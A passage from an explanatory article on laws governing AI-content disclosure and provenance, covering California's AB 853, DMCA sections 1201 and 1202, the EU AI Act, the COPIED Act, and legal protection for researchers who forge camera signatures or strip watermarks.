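|---|---|---|
| Companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users | Hide a disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detector | 2 August 2026 |
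| Websites that offer AI generators for download | Not knowingly offer generators that fail to add the required disclosures | 1 January 2027 |
| Platforms with more than two million monthly users | Detect standard provenance data, show it to users, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Hide a disclosure in recordings by default, and let users choose whether to include it | Devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |

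California's AB 853 closes much of the gap that section 1202 leaves, because a platform can't excuse removing marks by saying it had no reason to expect infringement. The law mainly covers digital signatures and information about the device or system, such as the model of camera that took a photograph. It treats details that could identify the user as personal data and doesn't give them the same protection. Section 1202 may therefore protect a photographer's name better than AB 853 does, although AB 853 gives the camera's record more protection.

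Platforms and device makers must comply with these duties only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. A platform could perhaps keep the manifest but recompress the picture, so that the hash no longer matches. California also requires AI companies to add hidden marks that are extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as feasible, although researchers have removed many kinds of watermark with little loss of quality.

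For cameras, California's law requires a disclosure but doesn't specify how hard it must be to forge. The maker of a camera with a poorly protected key might comply, as long as the camera recorded the maker, model and time. If the law makes signatures common before they are hard to forge, readers may come to trust them too early.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A company found to have committed one violation a day for a year would owe about $1.8 million. A large platform could afford that, so the law's effect may depend on how courts count violations and how much companies dislike being sued by the state.

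The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. The requirement took effect in August 2026, but an amendment gave generators already on the market a few more months. Drafts of a voluntary code on marking recommend combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single technique is good enough. The Act does not require camera makers to sign photographs.

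US senators introduced the COPIED Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025. The bill would direct NIST to develop standards for provenance information and watermarks, and would require AI companies to let users attach provenance information to their work. It would forbid platforms from removing this information, and forbid anyone else from removing it as part of a deceptive practice. Companies would need consent before training on creative or news content that carries the information or once did. Neither an opt-out nor section 1202 reliably gives creators this protection in the US, though under the bill they would still have to prove that a company knew the information had once been there.

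### Protection for security research

All the known forgeries of camera signatures came from researchers who then announced them, so laws that discourage such work would also reduce what the public knows about weak cameras. In the US, whether a forgery involves circumvention depends on how the researcher did it. Adam Horshack, who got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken, used one of its ordinary functions and probably didn't circumvent anything. David Buchanan broke into Pixel phones, whose software is copyrighted and locked, so he may have.

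An exemption that began in 2015 covers good-faith security research on software in lawfully acquired devices. The researchers must avoid harming the public and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024, so it will come up for review in 2027. It would probably cover work like Buchanan's, but like every exemption it does not permit distributing the tools. Publishing a program that performs a break is therefore riskier than describing the break, which is fairly safe.

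Research on watermarks and perturbations fits the exceptions less well. The security exemption covers computer programs, not pictures, and the DMCA's permanent exception for encryption research doesn't obviously extend to marks that don't encrypt anything. Researchers need no exception if a perturbation isn't a protection measure under the DMCA. If a court decided that it was a copy control, they could study it but might be unable to publish their software, and the exemptions granted every three years could not authorize them to do so.

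Companies can also obstruct research without a lock. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for testing AI models for bias and other faults, because the obstacles came mainly from terms of service and suspended accounts. A researcher who queries a company's watermark detector thousands of times could face the same obstacles. The EU is somewhat more protective in principle. The preamble to the InfoSoc Directive states that the ban on circumvention should not hinder research into cryptography, but how much protection researchers get depends on national law.

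A constitutional challenge has not removed the uncertainty for US researchers. The professor and the inventor in the D.C. Circuit's case argued that section 1201 was unconstitutional and could not be applied to anyone. The court rejected that claim, so researchers have to challenge particular uses of the law one at a time. The COPIED Act would not threaten most researchers, because a researcher who strips credentials to test a system isn't deceiving anybody. However, the bill's explicit exception for security research is for platforms studying their own security.
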